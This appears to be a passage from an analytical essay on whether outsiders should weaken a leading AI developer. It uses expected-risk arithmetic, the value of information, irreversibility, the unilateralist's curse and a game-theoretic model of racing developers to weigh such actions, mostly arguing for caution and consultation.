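The example assumes *x* is known, but the runner-up's caution is uncertain too. Suppose the runner-up is cautious with probability *r*, and that it would win without a usable lead. Its risk is 20% if it is cautious and 40% if it isn't, which averages 40 − 20*r*. Under the formula, weakening the leader then helps only if *q* is below 4*r*/11, which means the runner-up has to be almost three times as likely to be cautious as the leader.

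Someone who can't tell the two developers apart should set *q* equal to *r*. The condition then always fails, so only a delay can justify weakening the leader. If the delay is worth 2 points, weakening the leader helps when *q* and *r* are both below about 0.29, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks both developers are probably incautious. The top three American companies have similar safety grades, so most outsiders can barely tell them apart.

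### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *x* is 30. Leaving the leader alone gives a total risk of 26.5%, and weakening it gives 30%. An outsider who could learn the leader's type before choosing would leave a cautious leader alone, for a risk of 16%, and weaken an incautious one, for a risk of 35%. The average is 25.5%, so learning the type first would lower the risk by 1 percentage point compared with leaving the leader alone in either case.

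The gain is small because the outsider would have left the leader alone anyway. The answer changes their decision only if the leader is incautious, and even then weakening the leader saves only 2 points. Information is worth most to someone close to the threshold. It is worth about 1.6 points at *q* = 0.18 but only 0.1 at *q* = 0.95.

Learning about the runner-up instead would be worth nothing in this case, because it could not change the decision. Even if the runner-up were certainly cautious, the threshold would be 0.36, which is below the *q* of 0.5. An investigator with limited time should therefore start with the leader's caution, which could change the decision.

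Real investigations can also be wrong. Suppose an inspector judges both cautious and incautious leaders correctly 80% of the time. If the inspector calls the leader incautious, the chance that it is cautious falls from 50% to 20%. That is still above the threshold of 0.18, so the outsider should leave the leader alone whatever the inspector reports, which means the report has no value. The inspector has to be right at least 82% of the time before the report can affect the decision. At 90% accuracy, the report is worth 0.45 points, less than half the value of a perfect one.

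Good's theorem, a standard result in decision theory, holds that free information never makes a decision worse on average. It assumes that gathering information doesn't change what is being observed, but inspecting a developer could make it more careful, which would be a bonus, or more secretive. The theorem also assumes that the decider has exact probabilities. Few people could honestly give a single number for a developer's caution, and many would give a range such as 10% to 60%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. When *x* is 30, the threshold falls within the range from 10% to 60%, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine what such a person should do.

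### Waiting when some acts are irreversible

Finding out how cautious each developer is takes time, and some acts can't be undone. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the problem using the example of a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest isn't, perhaps because nobody has studied its species. The owner can always clear the forest later but can't bring it back once it's cleared. Waiting to learn more can therefore be the best choice, even when clearing now beats committing to permanent preservation on average. Quasi-option value is the amount by which waiting to learn beats the better of those two commitments.

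If *q* is 0.5, *x* is 30 and waiting has no downside, the quasi-option value is 1 point, as before. Someone who would otherwise leave the leader alone can reasonably assume that waiting has no downside, because it only means leaving the leader alone for longer. Waiting has a greater downside for someone who would otherwise act at once.

Suppose *q* is only 0.1. Weakening the leader now gives a risk of 34%, and leaving it alone gives 34.9%. Learning its type first would lower the risk to 33.1% if the setback worked just as well later. But if a late setback did only half as much good, the risk would be 34%, the same as acting now. Someone this suspicious should therefore act at once if they expect waiting to remove more than half of the setback's benefit.

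Economists have known since 1974 that it can be better to delay an irreversible all-or-nothing investment, even when waiting has drawbacks. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the same principle holds widely when people can choose how much to commit. The more someone expects to learn, the more choices their first step should leave open. A critic of the leading developer might therefore support a three-month restriction on it before considering a leak of its methods, which nobody could undo.

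The OECD chapter notes that there is nothing to gain from waiting if ignorance can't be resolved. Within a few months, outsiders should know whether Anthropic kept to its training delay, and perhaps what the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have found. But they may not learn how a company would behave at the most dangerous moment until it arrives.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act sooner. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming can't be reversed either, as the OECD chapter explains. Likewise, a developer that outsiders have severely weakened may never recover, but neither would a world that had lost control of its AI. Whether to wait depends on which of the two is more likely to happen before better evidence arrives.

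### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful calculation may use the wrong numbers, and the people who act on such a calculation are more likely than others to have them wrong. Suppose ten donors want only to prevent a catastrophe, and each could pay for a lawsuit that would seriously set back the leader but would in fact make a catastrophe more likely. Each donor studies the evidence separately and has a 90% chance of seeing that the lawsuit is a bad idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them sues.

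Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person estimates the value of an act as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The chance rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

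One of their historical examples is close to the question of weakening a leader. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He thought the discovery threatened humanity and at first decided to tell nobody. When the war began, he told colleagues because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

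The unilateralist's curse is worst for actions that one person or organisation can take alone, such as leaking research, financing a large lawsuit, founding a rival company or, since any one of several governments could do it, state sabotage. It affects consumer boycotts much less, because a boycott achieves little unless many people agree with it. The curse also matters less when people share their evidence and their mistakes, since ten donors who all trust the same adviser are closer to one decision-maker than to ten. But the whole group can then be wrong together, in which case consulting each other won't help.

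To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people should be less willing to act alone. The simplest way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. People who still disagree can keep their own opinion but let the group decide. If they can't vote, each person can imagine a vote and act only if they think most of the others would approve.

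A person can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. If their decision matters only when everyone else has held back, they should ask what the others saw that they missed. If an act's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and is typically about as large as people's errors in estimating it, each of four potential actors should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

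*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, calculates how large this correction should be. In one case, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether an act is good, and good and bad acts are equally common. A person who thinks the act is good should go ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this lowers the chance that somebody carries out a bad act from 99% to 43%. A majority vote would lower it to 2%, so consulting people works far better than correcting for the curse alone.

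Deciding who should vote is harder. The people most able to weaken a leading AI developer include its commercial rivals, but the model assumes disinterested actors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who decided the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means. They suggest that the voters might include everyone the act would affect, or everyone competent to judge it. In practice, a private donor might consult several informed people who don't already dislike that developer.

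A veto has the same flaw in reverse. If any one member of a group can block an act, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group rejects too many good ideas. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* applies this to censorship, where a single reviewer who can suppress a post can make the same kind of mistake as a single author who publishes it. So a coalition of safety groups shouldn't give every member a veto over its campaigns. The problem is harder to avoid in an agreement to slow down, because any leading developer can spoil it by refusing to join.

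### Why the most worried may race hardest

A second bias affects people who think they know a safer developer than the leader. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers, each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other does. *V* is the value of winning, *I* is the cost of deploying, *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do to each developer, and π is the probability that the AI is safe. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize:

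- The developer that deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The other developer wins nothing but suffers any catastrophe, so it can expect −(1 − π)*D*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves π*V* − *I*. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out because each developer would suffer it no matter which developer deployed. So a developer that is sure its rival will deploy has no reason to hold back, however bad the catastrophe would be.

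Now suppose a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. It puts the two probabilities of safety at π_self and π_rival, and the advantage of going first becomes

π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*. It is the harm the developer expects to prevent by deploying before its less careful rival. The more the developer fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium and the smaller the prize for which it will deploy first. Suppose *I* is 5, and the developer thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 60%. If it ignores catastrophe, it will deploy first only when the prize is worth more than 6.25. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10, the premium is 2 and the threshold falls to 3.75. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 25, it will deploy first for any prize.

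Tan thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified going faster in this way. When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and if they are equally safe, neither should count any premium. But both hurry because of the premium they believe in. The effect disappears for someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain whoever wins, because both probabilities of safety are then close to zero.

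The premium can be justified, because going first reduces the risk if a developer is in fact safer and its rival is about to deploy. The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan defends it by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. Without that assumption, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

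Under Tan's own assumptions, racing also sacrifices some safety by leaving less time for research. In his model, the probability of safety rises with research time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.7 a year, the probability is about 50% after one year and 75% after two. If both developers waited the second year, the odds would improve by 25 percentage points, which is more than the 20 points the developer in the example hoped to gain by beating its rival.

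The same reasoning can mislead outsiders who back a favoured challenger. If they shift 20 percentage points of the chance of winning from the leader to the challenger, they prevent an expected harm of 0.2 × *D* × (π_challenger − π_leader). An enormous *D* can make a large effort seem justified even when the difference in safety is slight, but it has no bearing on which developer is safer. If the backers are wrong about that, a large *D* means they do a great deal of harm.

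People who choose a challenger to support are also likely to overrate it. Suppose three challengers are equally safe, and a donor's estimates of their safety have random errors of about 10 percentage points. On average, the one that looks safest will look about 8 points safer than it is. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A donor who has friends at the challenger, or who has heard its promises but never seen how it behaves in the lead, may overrate it by more.

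Frightening news makes the premium larger. In Tan's model, a serious but survivable AI accident, the kind of "warning shot" that some people hope would persuade developers to slow down, may raise each developer's estimate of *D*. Developers that think they are safer than their rivals then race harder. Backers could react in the same way and give more money to their favourites, which would speed up all of them.

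Tan suggests two remedies that don't require choosing between the developers. Regulators could make a developer put up money before deploying and keep it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. To match the harm to both developers, the sum would have to be 2*D*. No company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still deter some unsafe deployments. Alternatively, the winner could give half its profits to the other developer, so that neither would have a commercial reason to be first. This wouldn't remove the saviour premium, because a developer that distrusts its rival would still want to win first. Trustworthy evidence about both developers would do more to reduce that distrust.

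### Inaction can be biased too

Advice to doubt one's own judgement and consult others tends to favour whoever is already ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, habit and fear of punishment. It names Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among those who did much good by defying the people around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. An employee who knows something damaging about a leading developer, and whose colleagues all own shares in it, probably needs less encouragement to conform than a billionaire planning a rival company.

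People also tend to prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent power cuts but lower rates. About 60% of each group preferred their existing service and rates, and only about 6% wanted the other group's. A related error, omission bias, leads people to accept a worse outcome from doing nothing over a better one from acting.

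Their test for such bias is to imagine the opposite change. Someone who thinks shortening the leader's lead by a month would be bad should ask whether lengthening it by a month would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present lead is the best one.

Such an explanation is possible in the worked example, but only for a narrow range of *q*. Suppose outsiders could instead help the leader, raising its chance of winning from 70% to 90%, and the extra lead didn't make it safer. With *x* at 30, helping the leader is best if *q* is above 0.33, and weakening it is best if *q* is below 0.18. Leaving it alone is best only in between, because weakening would destroy a lead that a cautious developer could use, while helping would make an incautious one more likely to win. At *q* = 0.5, helping the leader lowers the risk from 26.5% to 25.5%. Someone who uses those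 numbers to oppose a lawsuit against the leader should therefore be willing to support the leader, or explain what the example leaves out.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the drawbacks or risks of making a change can be a good reason to leave things alone. Attacking a company can make it hostile or secretive, and those drawbacks are separate from the value of its lead. A person can separate the two by imagining that the leader had lost two months to a data centre fire that was nobody's fault. Someone who would want to help it recover the lost time values its lead. Someone who would be glad of the delay, but opposes a lawsuit that would cause the same delay, objects to the method and should look for a less hostile way to slow the leader down.
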